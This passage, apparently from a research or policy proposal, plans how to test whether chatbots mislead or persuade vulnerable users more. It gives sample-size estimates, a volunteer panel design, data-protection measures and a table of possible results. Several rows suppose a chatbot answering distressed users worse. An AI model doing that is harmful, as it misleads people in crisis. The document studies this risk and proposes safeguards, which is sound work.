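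Even a very large random sample can include too few severely vulnerable users to detect a higher risk among them. Suppose 1% of replies to most users are misleading, compared with 2% of replies to severely vulnerable users. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 1,500 conversations with severely vulnerable users, however many conversations with other users were included. If severely vulnerable users account for one conversation in 300, as on Claude, a random sample would need about 460,000 conversations. Detecting the same difference within a topic that makes up a tenth of their conversations would take about 4.6 million. The real numbers would be higher, because repeated conversations with the same person add less information than conversations with new people.

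A panel of volunteers could fill the gaps in the transcripts by sharing their chatbot logs and regularly answering questions about their finances, anxiety and recent decisions. People willing to do this would be unusual, but a panel is the only practical way to connect a conversation with any harm it caused someone months later.

The evaluation would create sensitive data. Hackenburg and colleagues say they withheld most of their transcripts because they often contain personal data, and because transcripts labelled with how far each person moved could help someone train a more persuasive model. Records of what persuades people in crisis would be even more sensitive. Developers should therefore keep the transcripts in a secure system, let outside researchers run approved analyses there, and publish only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. They should never attach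 a vulnerability rating to a user's account or let a sales team see it, and they should delete the ratings once the analysis is finished.

### What different results would imply

| Result | Likely implication |
|---|---|
| Induced anxiety increases movement towards true and false claims equally | Anxious people are easier to persuade, and whether this harms them depends on how accurate the chatbot is |
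| Induced anxiety increases movement towards false claims only | Anxiety weakens discernment, so accuracy and clear warnings matter more for anxious people |
| People in hardship move further, but the economic-threat task has no effect | Long-term hardship, or something that accompanies it, may matter; the task may also have been too mild |
| Anxious people move further with AI and with humans | The problem is persuasion in general, and rules on AI alone would leave much of it in place |
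| No difference between groups, with a narrow interval | Susceptibility is similar, so any concentration of harm comes from exposure or from what a mistake costs |
| No difference between groups, with a wide interval | The trial was too small to say |
| Models give worse answers to distressed prompts, but people are equally susceptible | The developer can reduce the extra risk by changing the model |
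| Vulnerable users meet more misleading replies overall, but not within topics | They ask about riskier subjects, so safeguards should cover those subjects for everyone |
| Vulnerable users meet more misleading replies within topics too | The chatbot may respond badly to distress, which matched prompts can check |
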